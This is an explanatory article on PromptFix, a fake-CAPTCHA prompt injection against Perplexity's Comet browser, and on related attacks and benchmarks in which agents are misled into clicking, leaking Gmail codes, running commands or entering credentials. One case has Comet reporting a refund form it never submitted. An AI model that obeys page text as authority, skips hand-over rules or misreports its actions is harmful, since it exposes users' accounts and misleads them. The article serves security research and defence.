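# PromptFix: instructions for AI browsers hidden in a fake CAPTCHA

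## How AI browsers read pages, and why a fake CAPTCHA can mislead them

PromptFix is an attack on AI browsers. A web page shows a fake CAPTCHA, a test for telling humans from automated programs, and contains hidden text meant to make the browser's AI agent click a button on the user's behalf. The security company Guardio demonstrated the attack in August 2025 against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and the click downloaded a file.

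An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent, a language model that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. In the usual layout, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, the web page stays in the main window, where the user can still click on it, and the agent sits in a side panel. The user can ask the agent to summarise the page, or give it a whole task and let it open sites, press buttons and fill in forms.

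### The agent's cycle

Such an agent works in a loop. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Gemini models, describes one version in four steps. First, the software around the model sends it the user's request and a screenshot of the current page. The model then returns a proposed action, such as clicking a certain point or typing text. The software performs that action in the browser, unless a safety check blocks it or requires the user's approval first. Finally, the software takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

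The model only produces commands. The surrounding program, which researchers call the harness, does the clicking. The harness also keeps an interaction history. According to Wang and colleagues, this history accumulates the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses, and the model receives it as context for later steps. A sentence the agent read on one page can therefore still affect what it does several pages later.

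### Page text, screenshots and what a person cannot see

A browser turns a page's code (HTML) into a tree of headings, links, buttons and text boxes called the document object model, or DOM. Styling rules, written in a language called CSS, then determine how each element looks and whether it appears on the screen. The model needs some representation of the page to propose an action, and the harness can supply the DOM or text derived from it, a screenshot of the displayed page, or both.

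Page code is long. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight in kilograms took up more than 100 lines of HTML. Many agents instead use the accessibility tree, a condensed description of the page that browsers generate for screen readers and similar aids, where the same field needed only a few lines. But many websites fall short of accessibility standards, which leaves gaps in the tree, so designers often add a screenshot. The choice between text and screenshots also affects how the agent acts. Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that with text, the harness gives each element an identifier and the model names the one to click; with only a picture, the model has to work out the coordinates.

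Styling can remove an element from the screen but leave it in the tree. This matters for security because an agent that reads the tree receives the hidden words like any others. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how websites might identify agents, notes that reading the DOM can expose an agent to content that is hidden, off-screen or visually played down for human users. PromptFix relied on this by placing its instructions in a text box that CSS made invisible, according to Guardio's *Scamlexity*, the report that introduced the attack.

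Some harnesses discard invisible elements before the page reaches the model. The test environment in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), for example, drops elements that are off-screen, styled not to display, or covered by something else. Whether a hidden instruction reaches the model therefore depends on the product, and probably on its version.

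Working from screenshots protects an agent from words that never appear on the screen, but an attacker can still put misleading text or images in plain view. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack, WebInject, that steers such agents by making calculated changes to a page's pixels. The attacker needs inside access to the agent to compute these changes. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web agent security, observes that hybrid designs, which use both channels, are more flexible but also give an attacker more ways in.

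Guardio later intercepted the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers for *AgenticBlabbering*, published in March 2026, and saw the agent issue commands such as navigate, click, type and wait. That version of Comet had two main ways of reading a page. By default, it used a Screenshot tool, which captured the page and sent it to the servers for text recognition or image analysis. It could also use ReadPage, which converted the DOM into labelled blocks of text that described what was clickable and where. In one experiment, Guardio repeatedly revised a scam page and tested it on Comet. The agent began with screenshots and used ReadPage only once the page looked respectable.

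Guardio's researchers thought this conversion could reduce some basic injection risks. They also saw a new weakness in it, because a page can change after the agent reads it and before the agent clicks.

These details date from seven months after the PromptFix report, and Comet may have worked differently in August 2025. Guardio wrote then that the agent scanned a shop's HTML directly, and that PromptFix's hidden text flowed into the agent's prompt as it processed the page. This is consistent with an agent that reads text, but Guardio did not identify the tool it used.

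### One prompt for the user and the page

Hidden text on a page is harmful mainly because the model may treat it as instructions to follow, not just as content to read. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's content into one input, the prompt, so an attacker who can write on the page can write part of the prompt. In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model obeys them instead of its user.

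*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), explains why models follow injected instructions, using the example of a recruiter's system. The system instructs a model to judge whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply, although the candidate has no authority over the system.

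SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Developers largely fixed this with parameterised queries, which mark the field's contents as data so that the database engine can't interpret them as commands. David C argues that language models can't be fixed the same way because they have no separate channels for commands and data. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling untrusted passages and training models to give them less weight, but neither measure guarantees that a model won't follow instructions in those passages.

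In the summer of 2025, Comet did not even have the labels. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but they demonstrated the flaw with a working attack, and Perplexity acknowledged it.

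Guardio distinguishes PromptFix from cruder injections, which simply order the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The hidden text in PromptFix contained a story in which clicking the button would help the user. Both kinds of injection work because a stranger's text can guide the model's actions, but a plausible story is harder to filter out. David C warns against defences that search for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and a story of this kind need not contain any suspicious phrase.

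### Acting as the logged-in user

The damage a misled agent can do depends on what it can access. Comet acts inside the user's own browser, which may already be logged in to email, a bank and social media, and may have saved addresses and card details. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension works in a similar way. Anthropic states that Claude shares the browser's login state and can access any site the user has signed in to. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a different arrangement, in which the agent uses a browser on a remote computer, with its own cookies and no access to the user's open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins. This reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because the user can still sign in to sites through the remote browser, and those sessions persist.

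Ordinary browsers have long protected users from hostile sites with the same-origin policy, which prevents a script from one origin from reading data belonging to another. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a user who has attacker.com open in one tab and bank.com in another. The policy stops the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's page or its cookies, even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, the aim is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones.

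The policy restricts scripts, but not a person who copies a figure from one tab and pastes it into another, because that person has authorised the transfer. An agent fits neither case well, because it moves between sites with the user's access but may be following a page's instructions. Wang and colleagues compare injected text to a script that runs on the agent.

In Brave's demonstration of this effect, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the email address in the user's Perplexity account, fetched a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment. The agent carried the data between origins itself, without any script crossing from one to another.

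Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in early 2026 and concluded that in several of them the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They completed a data theft attack on one product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. For Comet, they showed only that the agent had the access such an attack needs.

The PromptFix demonstration did not need to cross between sites, because the button was on the attacker's own page. Iqbal notes that browsers block certain sensitive operations, such as opening pop-ups, until the user does something on the page, and display the site's address so that the user can check it. PromptFix exploited the assumption behind these measures that a person is acting and looking, which may not be true when an agent is in control. The user's logins could let such an attack go further. Guardio argued that the same method could make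 an agent send emails containing personal details or open up the victim's cloud storage, though its PromptFix demonstration used only a harmless file.

### ClickFix and the CAPTCHA hand-over

Guardio modelled PromptFix on ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error or verification page to persuade people to run a malicious command. *ClickFix Attacks*, a University of Florida warning to its staff and students, explains how it works. The page tells visitors to complete some steps to prove they are human or to fix a browser error, and it places a command on their clipboard. Following the steps, they open a system tool, the Run dialog on Windows or the Terminal on a Mac, then paste and run the command. Often the instructions list only the keys to press, so victims may not realise they are pasting anything. On some pages, the command shown differs from the one that the copy button supplies.

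The method works well enough to have spread quickly. The university reports that ClickFix attacks linked to phishing emails quadrupled between May 2024 and May 2025. In September 2026, NCSC New Zealand's *Compromised Websites Serving ClickFix Pages* (2026) warned that criminals were using hacked WordPress sites to show fake CAPTCHAs and install password-stealing software. Automated defences often miss the attack because victims run the command themselves.

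PromptFix keeps the fake CAPTCHA but replaces the pasted command with a click that starts a drive-by download, in which a file reaches a computer from a web page without the user's informed consent. The attack therefore doesn't need aTerminal, which an agent in a browser may not have. The title of Guardio's report, "Scamlexity", is also its name for the wider shift to scams that have to deceive a person's agent instead of the person.

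In principle, a CAPTCHA is a poor place to attack an agent, because several developers want their agents to stop there. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), which announced an early browsing agent seven months before Guardio's report, says the company trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to deal with it. Google gives developers a sample instruction that forbids the agent to solve or bypass any CAPTCHA without first asking the user, even if it is able to. This practice respects the purpose of the CAPTCHA and also brings a human back to look at the page.

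Agents have followed it unevenly in practice. A reviewer for Android Authority sent ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, to buy groceries from Walmart. When the site required a human to press and hold a button, the agent asked the reviewer to take control. PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* cites one user's report that an OpenAI agent clicked an "I am not a robot" box by itself, and another user's report that an agent refused a CAPTCHA. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that agents are less likely to stop at a simple tick-box than at a puzzle.

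Guardio writes that Comet's agent should have stopped and asked the human, as its developers had programmed it to do, but it is harder to establish how firm that rule was. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of deployed agents, found that Comet proceeds autonomously once a user has started it, without the approval steps that ChatGPT agent has for sensitive operations. It also found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet's agent.

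If the rule that agents should hand CAPTCHAs over to people exists only in a model's training or written instructions, the model has to decide whether the rule applies to the current page, and text on that page can influence the decision. PromptFix's hidden text presented its CAPTCHA as an exception, a special kind that an AI agent was allowed to complete for its user.

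## What Guardio tested and what Comet did

Nati Tal, Guardio's head of research, and Shaked Chen, a researcher there, published *Scamlexity* on 20 August 2025. They tried three scams on Comet, and only PromptFix contained hidden instructions. The other two were a fake shop and a phishing email, which people have had years to learn to spot. Guardio chose Comet because, in the company's view, it was then the only public AI browser that would click links and carry out tasks by itself. Comet was about a month old and came with a $200-a-month subscription, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*.

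### The blood test results

In the PromptFix scenario, a scammer posing as the victim's doctor's office sends a message with a link to "recent blood test results". The victim asks the AI assistant to handle it, and the assistant follows the link to a page with a CAPTCHA.

A person looking at that page would see a harmless-looking checkbox. The agent also receives the contents of an invisible text box, where Guardio claimed that this was a special "AI-friendly" CAPTCHA that an agent could solve for its human by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a file that Guardio had made harmless.

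Guardio's write-up does not make clear whether a person could have seen the button. According to CTech's *The new fraud frontier*, published the same day, only the model could see it, and The Hacker News also describes invisible buttons. If the button was invisible, the only warning for a user watching the screen would have been an ordinary checkbox.

The demonstration ended with the download. Guardio argues that the file could just as easily have been malware, planted on the victim's machine without their knowledge. An attacker could have chosen a different file, but a downloaded program usually does nothing until someone opens it, and Guardio does not report that Comet opened this one. ClickFix infects a machine by getting the victim to run a malicious command, whereas this demonstration showed only that PromptFix could get a file onto the machine.

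### Persuading a model and overriding it

Guardio distinguishes PromptFix from injections that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. It says it instead borrowed from the social engineering that scammers use on people, and appealed to the agent's "core design goal" of helping its human quickly and without hesitation.

The two approaches differ in how the attacker writes the text. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) classify injections by their construction. They describe six decisions that a model makes before it acts on an instruction, each of which an attacker can try to influence. These include decisions about the instruction itself, the reason to comply, and the situation the model is in. PromptFix supplied a reason to comply, that the click would help the user. It arguably also supplied a false situation by presenting a check meant for humans as one made for agents. Damianakis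 and Psounis labelled thousands of published attacks and found that attackers usually combine several techniques, so an attacker can use both an order and a story.

Both approaches still depend on the model mistakenly treating text from a web page as an instruction with high authority. Under the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, text from a web page has no authority, however it is phrased.

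PromptFix relied on this mistake. Its hidden text claimed to give the agent permission to pass the check, but a web page has no authority to override a developer's rule that CAPTCHAs go to the user. An agent that gave the page no such authority could have read the claim and still asked its user what to do.

Guardio's distinction still has some merit. An agent has to trust some of what it reads on a page, because it can't book a train ticket without relying on the button labels. A false label can mislead an agent about what a click will do even if the agent never mistakes page text for a command, and a filter that looks for commands would miss that label.

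Seven months later, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu described the same difficulty in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). They write that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and argue that detecting one becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Their example is a 2025 email that looked like a routine follow-up about company restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve and submit an employee's details. The email worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. Its false authorisation served the same purpose as PromptFix's "AI-friendly" label. OpenAI does not treat such attacks as a separate class, and recommends limiting what a misled agent can do.

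Guardio's experiment also can't show that persuasion works better than an override, because the company published no test of a plain override on Comet. Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* (2025) claims that a hidden override fooled Comet too, but Guardio mentions the override only as an example of how other attackers work.

### The fake Walmart shop

For the first of the two conventional scams, Guardio created a fake Walmart shop with a single prompt to Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions. The site had product listings and a working checkout. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* calls its logo and web address obviously wonky. The researchers opened the site themselves, as a victim might after clicking a misleading advertisement, and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch.

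In some runs, Comet found the watch, put it in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details from the browser's autofill data, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others, it refused because something seemed suspicious, or it asked the user to finish the checkout by hand. Guardio says it ran the test multiple times but does not say how often each outcome occurred. Tom's Guide's *AI browsers can't tell legitimate websites from malicious ones* reports that Comet handed over the details "in most cases", which Guardio's account does not support.

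The wording of the request may have mattered. Moonlock, describing Guardio's video, reports that the user told Comet about the site and asked it to buy the watch and complete all the forms and the checkout. That request authorises more than the five-word one quoted in Guardio's text, and Moonlock also calls some of the tests heavily leading. When a journalist tried shopping with Comet for iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, it filled the cart but would not check out with personal and payment details. Guardio's own runs sometimes ended the same way, and the iTnews result also suggests that a completed purchase was far from certain.

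Even with a broad request, Comet should have noticed that the shop was not Walmart. Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns browsers about known dangerous sites, did not block the page either. That is weak evidence against the service, because a shop researchers have just built has had little time to acquire a bad reputation.

### The false email from Wells Fargo

The third scenario tested Comet on an inbox. Guardio sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo, an American bank. The email linked to a phishing page that criminals had been running for several days and that Safe Browsing had not yet flagged. This scenario is therefore a better test of Safe Browsing than the fake shop.

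Comet marked the email as a to-do item from the bank and opened the link without checking the address. It then treated the fake login page as genuine, prompted the user to enter credentials and helped fill in the form. Because Comet handled every step from the email to the website, the user never saw the suspicious sender or had a chance to inspect the link. The user would also tend to trust a page that the assistant had opened.

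Several press reports made this sound worse than it was. Engadget wrote that Comet "blithely dumped" a bank username and password into the site. The Hacker News also said Comet entered the credentials, and iTnews said it filled them in automatically. None of the three mentions that Comet prompted the user first. Moonlock, which describes the video, reports that Comet asked for the username and password before giving them to the site. CTech and CyberInsider also say Comet invited the user to log in.

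In the phishing test, the user could still have declined to supply a password, though with less information than someone who had opened the email personally. Guardio blurs this in its own summary, which describes the agent interacting with phishing pages and fake shops without the human's "awareness or ability to intervene".

Neither the shop nor the email contained text addressed to an AI agent. Comet failed these tests because it did not recognise a fraud, so even a perfect defence against hidden instructions would not have helped. Some coverage confused these tests with PromptFix. Hackread attributed the purchase to PromptFix in its headline, *AI Browsers Can Be Tricked Into Paying Fake Stores in PromptFix Attack*, and wrote that fake CAPTCHAs lead agents to phishing sites and fake shops. Guardio's fake CAPTCHA led only to a download.

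### The same click in ChatGPT

Guardio also tried PromptFix on ChatGPT's agent mode, although *Scamlexity* does not include that result. The company told The Hacker News that it had got the agent "to click the button or carry out actions as instructed". The file was downloaded to the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and not to the user's computer.

The statement suggests that the weakness was not unique to Comet. It also separates whether a story can mislead an agent from what happens afterwards, which the Comet test did not do. The hidden text misled both agents, but only Comet put the file on the user's own computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented sandboxing for Comet.

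This kind of sandbox helps most against malicious files, but does less to protect accounts the user has signed in to through the remote browser. In its statement, Guardio does not specify which actions the ChatGPT agent carried out besides the click, or how many attempts they took.

### How much the demonstration can establish

PromptFix worked on a browser that people were already paying for, through a web page that needed no access to Perplexity's systems. One success proves that such a vulnerability exists, but Guardio published neither a number of attempts nor a success rate for PromptFix, so its test doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against ordinary users. An attack that worked once in fifty attempts could produce the same demonstration as one that worked every time. Comet's behavior did vary in the shop test, where it sometimes paid and sometimes refused on the same site.

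For comparison, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) paired 18 everyday tasks with 35 injection texts, which gave 630 attempts for each of six models. It counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked the planted button or link, and reported each model's attack success rate with a margin of error. It also measured how often each agent completed its tasks without an attack. The tests used copies of popular websites instead of a commercial AI browser, so Guardio's demonstration is more realistic.

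Guardio also published no comparison page with the same checkbox and button but without the hidden text. Such a page would have shown how often Comet clicked without being told to. Comet could have done so, given the user's report that an OpenAI agent ticked an "I am not a robot" box unprompted. The story about an AI-friendly CAPTCHA probably influenced Comet, especially if only the model could see the button, but the published result can't show by how much.

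The tests had no known victims. The PromptFix file was harmless, and the card details in the shop test went to a site the researchers had built. Even so, the OECD's AI incident monitor classed the findings as an "AI Incident", its category for harm that has occurred, instead of as a hazard. The explanation in OECD's *PromptFix Attacks Expose Critical Vulnerabilities in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) is labelled as AI-generated and cites tests showing "realized harm or high likelihood of harm". Guardio's evidence fits "high likelihood of harm" better than "realized harm".

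Guardio inferred from the permissions an agent holds that an attack could have more serious consequences, such as the agent emailing personal details or sharing files from the victim's cloud storage. This is reasonable for Comet, given what Brave had made it do with a user's Gmail. But Guardio did not show that a fake CAPTCHA could lead Comet to do these things, and an agent that will click a button might still not send private data.

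Guardio's broadest claim was that scammers need to break only one AI model and can then reuse the attack endlessly. It said they could even train a scam-writing AI against the victim's agent until the scam worked flawlessly. In August 2025, Guardio supported this with a schematic diagram but no experiment. Many users share one model, so a successful page could be reused widely, but Comet's varied behaviour in the shop suggests the page would not work on every visit.

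Guardio has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells consumers protection against scams, including a browser extension, and offers a detection engine to companies that make AI browsers and agents. *Scamlexity* recommends remedies, including phishing detection and site reputation checks, that are close to what Guardio sells. When Guardio announced an $80 million funding round, it promised new layers of protection for people who use AI agents and browsers. It also described a partnership with Lovable, the service it had used to build the fake Walmart shop, under which Guardio's engine scans every new Lovable site before launch. This commercial interest doesn't make the demonstration false, but it gives Guardio a reason to publicise Comet's failures more than its refusals, and readers can't correct for that without run counts.

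## Other tests of false checks and false stories on AI agents

Others had misled AI agents with fake checks before Guardio did. Two tests in the spring of 2025 used a similar disguise, one of them on Comet itself, and academic groups have since measured how often related deceptions succeed.

### A fake CAPTCHA before Comet's launch

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits, which tested Comet's AI features in April 2025, before the browser's release. The testers assumed that a user asks the assistant to summarise a page that an attacker controls, and tried to make the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. All five exploits they built succeeded.

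Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, groups its prompt injection methods into four techniques: false instructions for summarising the page, fake security mechanisms, fake system messages and fake user requests. The testers found that Comet's agent was more likely to obey an instruction when the page presented it as a security measure, such as a CAPTCHA. They published no success rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

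One exploit relied only on a fake security mechanism. A page told the agent that it had to copy the text of a second page as part of an abuse check. It also said that the data would be discarded and that refusing would lead to a 24-hour lockout. The second page redirected to Gmail, and the agent copied and submitted the user's email.

### A ClickFix page for Claude

Johann Rehberger adapted ClickFix to an AI agent three months before Guardio did, and showed the result at a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025. His target was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was operating a whole desktop computer, not only a browser. According to *AI ClickFix*, his write-up on Embrace The Red, the page stayed close to the original scam, and Claude followed its visible instructions to paste a command into a terminal and run it.

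Claude sometimes refused the early versions. Rehberger suspected that the page looked too much like a CAPTCHA, which Claude had been trained to leave to the user. He reworded the page so that it no longer resembled a check for humans, and the refusals almost disappeared. He gives no count of attempts, and his explanation is a guess, but it fits what Guardio found later: PromptFix's hidden text also made the rule about leaving CAPTCHAs to the user seem not to apply.

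| Test | Target | Disguise | Text aimed at the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits, April 2025 | Comet before launch | CAPTCHA-style abuse check | Visibility unknown | Gmail messages sent to the testers |
| Embrace The Red, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a desktop | Check that no longer looked meant for humans | Visible | Command run in a terminal |
| Guardio, August 2025 | Comet after launch | Checkbox CAPTCHA | Hidden | Harmless file downloaded |

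PromptFix had the mildest result of the three, because the other two ended in stolen email and a running command, which do harm at once. Guardio added a target that customers were already using and a page that showed the person and the agent different things. In Rehberger's demonstration, anyone watching could have read the instructions and stopped the agent.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credited the audit with helping the company to "identify and close these gaps before launch". PromptFix does not contradict this, because it used a different text to obtain a different action from a later version of Comet. The two tests show that this kind of attack persisted, not that Perplexity left a particular flaw unfixed. The audit also suggests that a fix can be narrow. One exploit included a threatening system message with accidental spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected the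 spelling, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. If such a small change can decide whether an attack works, blocking one text gives little assurance that a different one will fail.

This type of attack now has a standard name, *AI Agent Clickbait*, from a MITRE catalogue of attack techniques. The entry covers deceptive web content that baits an agent into clicking buttons, copying code or opening particular pages.

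### Success rates for visible deceptions

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source agent frameworks, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 500 tasks. Their pages relied on methods that scammers use on people, not on hidden commands. The researchers combined five lures (a trusted identity, urgency, social proof, a reward, and an extra step inserted into the task) with four harms (excessive permissions, malicious downloads, disclosure of personal data, and disclosure of highly sensitive data). They set these combinations in everyday situations such as shopping, job applications and surveys.

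On average, agents took the harmful action in 67.5% of tasks. The rate varied little between frameworks, from 62.6% to 72.0%. Malicious downloads, the harm closest to PromptFix, succeeded in 69.9% of tasks. The extra step was the most effective lure at 76.0%, just ahead of a trusted identity, and urgency was the least effective at 62.6%. A fake CAPTCHA is a kind of extra step, since it appears to block the agent from the page the user wants.

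The Agent-E framework included a standing instruction that cautioned the agent about login and CAPTCHA requests. Attacks on it still succeeded in 70.6% of tasks. The tasks covered far more than CAPTCHAs, so the result is only an indirect test of that instruction.

The average also combines different kinds of failure. The attacks succeeded a little over half the time when the harmful action contradicted the user's request. They succeeded in 81.0% of tasks when the user wanted the action but the page's claims conflicted with facts the agent had, such as a company's real web address. Comet's purchase from the fake Walmart resembles this second kind of failure more than its click on the fake CAPTCHA does.

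A smaller experiment shows why it matters that Guardio had no comparison page. Wu, Hong and colleagues put a harmful request at the end of a course registration form. The agents complied in 55.0% of runs even without persuasive wording. Wording that presented the request as the next step towards the user's chosen course raised this to 78.4%, while wording about a different course lowered it to 48.4%.

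The researchers repeated some attacks on 104 test pages cloned from 26 real websites, where the success rate was 12.4% lower. They attribute the drop to agents getting lost on complicated pages, not to better judgement. They also built a defence, Supervisor, which checks each planned action against the user's task before the agent performs it. They report that it cut attack success by up to 78.1% on average.

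GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models have failed similar tests. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, placed false login prompts on copies of 80 web pages and gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks. Across four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the agents entered private data on the attacker's login page in an average of 86% of tasks. Across three agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o, the average was 79%. The attacker did not need to know the user's request. The researchers had supplied invented private details with each task, which made disclosure easier.

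*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) compared an attack note with a harmless one, a kind of control that Guardio's test lacked. The attack note, two visible sentences on a work page, presented a sensitive action as an unfinished step. The action was either approving another program's access to the user's account or registering a web address to receive the account's billing events. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the action in all 73 runs with the attack note and attempted it in none of the 92 runs with the harmless note. For the access request, the harmless version also removed the link to the approval page, so the difference there does not come from the wording alone.

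Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly that page text could not authorise any approval, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, which openly marked the note as untrusted. Wording also mattered, as a less direct note in small print misled Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in none. The perfect score therefore applies to one well-placed note and is not a general rate.

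The agents could also pass the deception on to the user. When Hossen made the service reject any approval that the user's task had not named, the agents still tried to give such approvals in all 70 attack runs. After 49 of the 53 blocked access requests, the agent told the user in its final summary to approve the request, which would have completed the attack.

### Hidden text in seven AI browsers

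All three studies used open-source agents and text that a person could have seen. Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined released products in late January and early February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude's Chrome extension accessed hidden elements on a page, but Comet, Gemini in Chrome and the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not. Guardio's original hidden text box might therefore not have reached Comet's model by then. However, the researchers observed only what the agents did in the test, and could not always tell whether a product was unable to do something or its model had declined.

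They also asked the agents to follow any instructions on a test page. ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode complied, while Comet, Claude and Gemini refused, even though the user had made the request. The instruction was deliberately simple, with no false check or story around it. Trail of Bits had found that such a disguise made Comet more likely to comply, so Comet's refusal here is weak evidence of how it would have handled PromptFix.

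The University of Washington, where both researchers work, publicised the study in July 2026 and quoted Kohlbrenner as saying that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". That judgement rests mainly on what a misled agent could reach. Comet, Claude and Gemini, like Atlas, read content that a page had embedded from another site. The researchers completed an attack only on Atlas, but they had not set out to write sophisticated injections, so this is weak evidence that the other products were safe.

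### Scams without hidden instructions

In a March 2026 experiment, Guardio showed that scammers could train a page against an AI browser, as it had claimed earlier. A program revised a fake pet shop's login page each time Comet rejected it. Comet warned the user about the first three versions and accepted the fourth, less than four minutes after the start. Comet then entered the login details and reported submitting a refund form that did not exist.

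This was an adaptive attack, and it shows that a refusal on the first visit may not last. Guardio reported one successful sequence with one fixed request, in which the user explicitly asked Comet to log in. It did not report trying the final page on other users' browsers or with other requests, though it repeated its view that such a page would work on everyone who relies on the same agent.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures more broadly how agents handle ordinary fraud. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and added 53 legitimate ones for comparison. They tested agents running on six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Depending on the model, the agents took the final harmful step, such as paying or submitting credentials, in 11% to 35% of the scam tasks. They completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the models that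 avoided more scams did not do so by refusing everything. The researchers had to add the telltale sign of fraud to about half of the scam sites because the saved pages did not show it.

When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the same models recognised between 88% and 100% of the scams. Some agents noted a suspicious condition during a task but went ahead because they took the user's request as permission to accept the site's terms. This may help explain why Comet bought a watch from an obviously fake Walmart site. A one-sentence warning made the agents harder to deceive, but also less likely to finish legitimate tasks.

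LayerX, a browser security company, tested six AI tools (ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension) with a different kind of false story, a fictional game, and all six gave up test login credentials. Mascellino (2026) reported the result in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* in June 2026, but LayerX had notified the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026, so the result may apply to older versions. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the other three companies did not reply.

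### Company demonstrations and academic measurements

In most of these tests, a page used a pretext such as a CAPTCHA, a login prompt, an access review or a game to make a harmful action look like a necessary or permitted part of the user's task. The text seldom had to be hidden; hiding it mainly keeps the user from noticing. Removing invisible elements would block PromptFix as Guardio built it, but not Rehberger's page or Hossen's note.

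The tests by security companies used real products and showed serious consequences, including stolen email and leaked credentials. But LayerX and Guardio sell protection against the dangers they demonstrated, and Trail of Bits sells audits like the one Perplexity bought. None of the three published the number of attempts behind its results. All six products LayerX tested failed, but that does not show how often any one of them would fail.

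The academic groups counted their attempts, and several included harmless pages for comparison. They mostly tested open-source frameworks on copied or invented pages, without the filters and approval steps that a vendor may build around its model. Their success rates ranged from 11% to 100%, but these can't be read as a trend because the pages, tasks and definitions of success differed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, partly funded by Microsoft, tested seven commercial browsers, including Microsoft's Edge, but did not try a false check. None of this work measured how often a fake CAPTCHA succeeds against a released AI browser, which is the figure most relevant to PromptFix.

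## How vendors responded and how well defences work

Perplexity does not appear to have answered Guardio's findings publicly. CyberInsider wrote at the time that the company had not responded, and iTnews asked it for comment but printed no reply. Guardio's March 2026 follow-up, in which Guardio misled Comet again, mentions no answer either. The two companies may have spoken privately, and *Scamlexity* does not say whether Guardio notified Perplexity before publishing.

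### Brave's report and the incomplete fix

Perplexity's response to Brave in the same weeks is better documented. On 25 July 2025, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of Brave reported the attack in which hidden text in a Reddit comment made Comet give away a login code. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and released a first fix two days later. Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, and Brave published its account on 20 August, the same day as Guardio. Brave then tested Comet again, found that Perplexity had still not fully fixed this kind of attack, and reported it again.

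Perplexity's head of communications nevertheless said "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The two statements may not conflict. A patch can stop the demonstration a researcher sent in while variations of it still work, as the earlier Trail of Bits audit suggested.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba told Perplexity to stop Comet's agent from shopping covertly on Amazon, and cited press coverage of Brave's and Guardio's findings.

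### Perplexity's detector and OpenAI's admission

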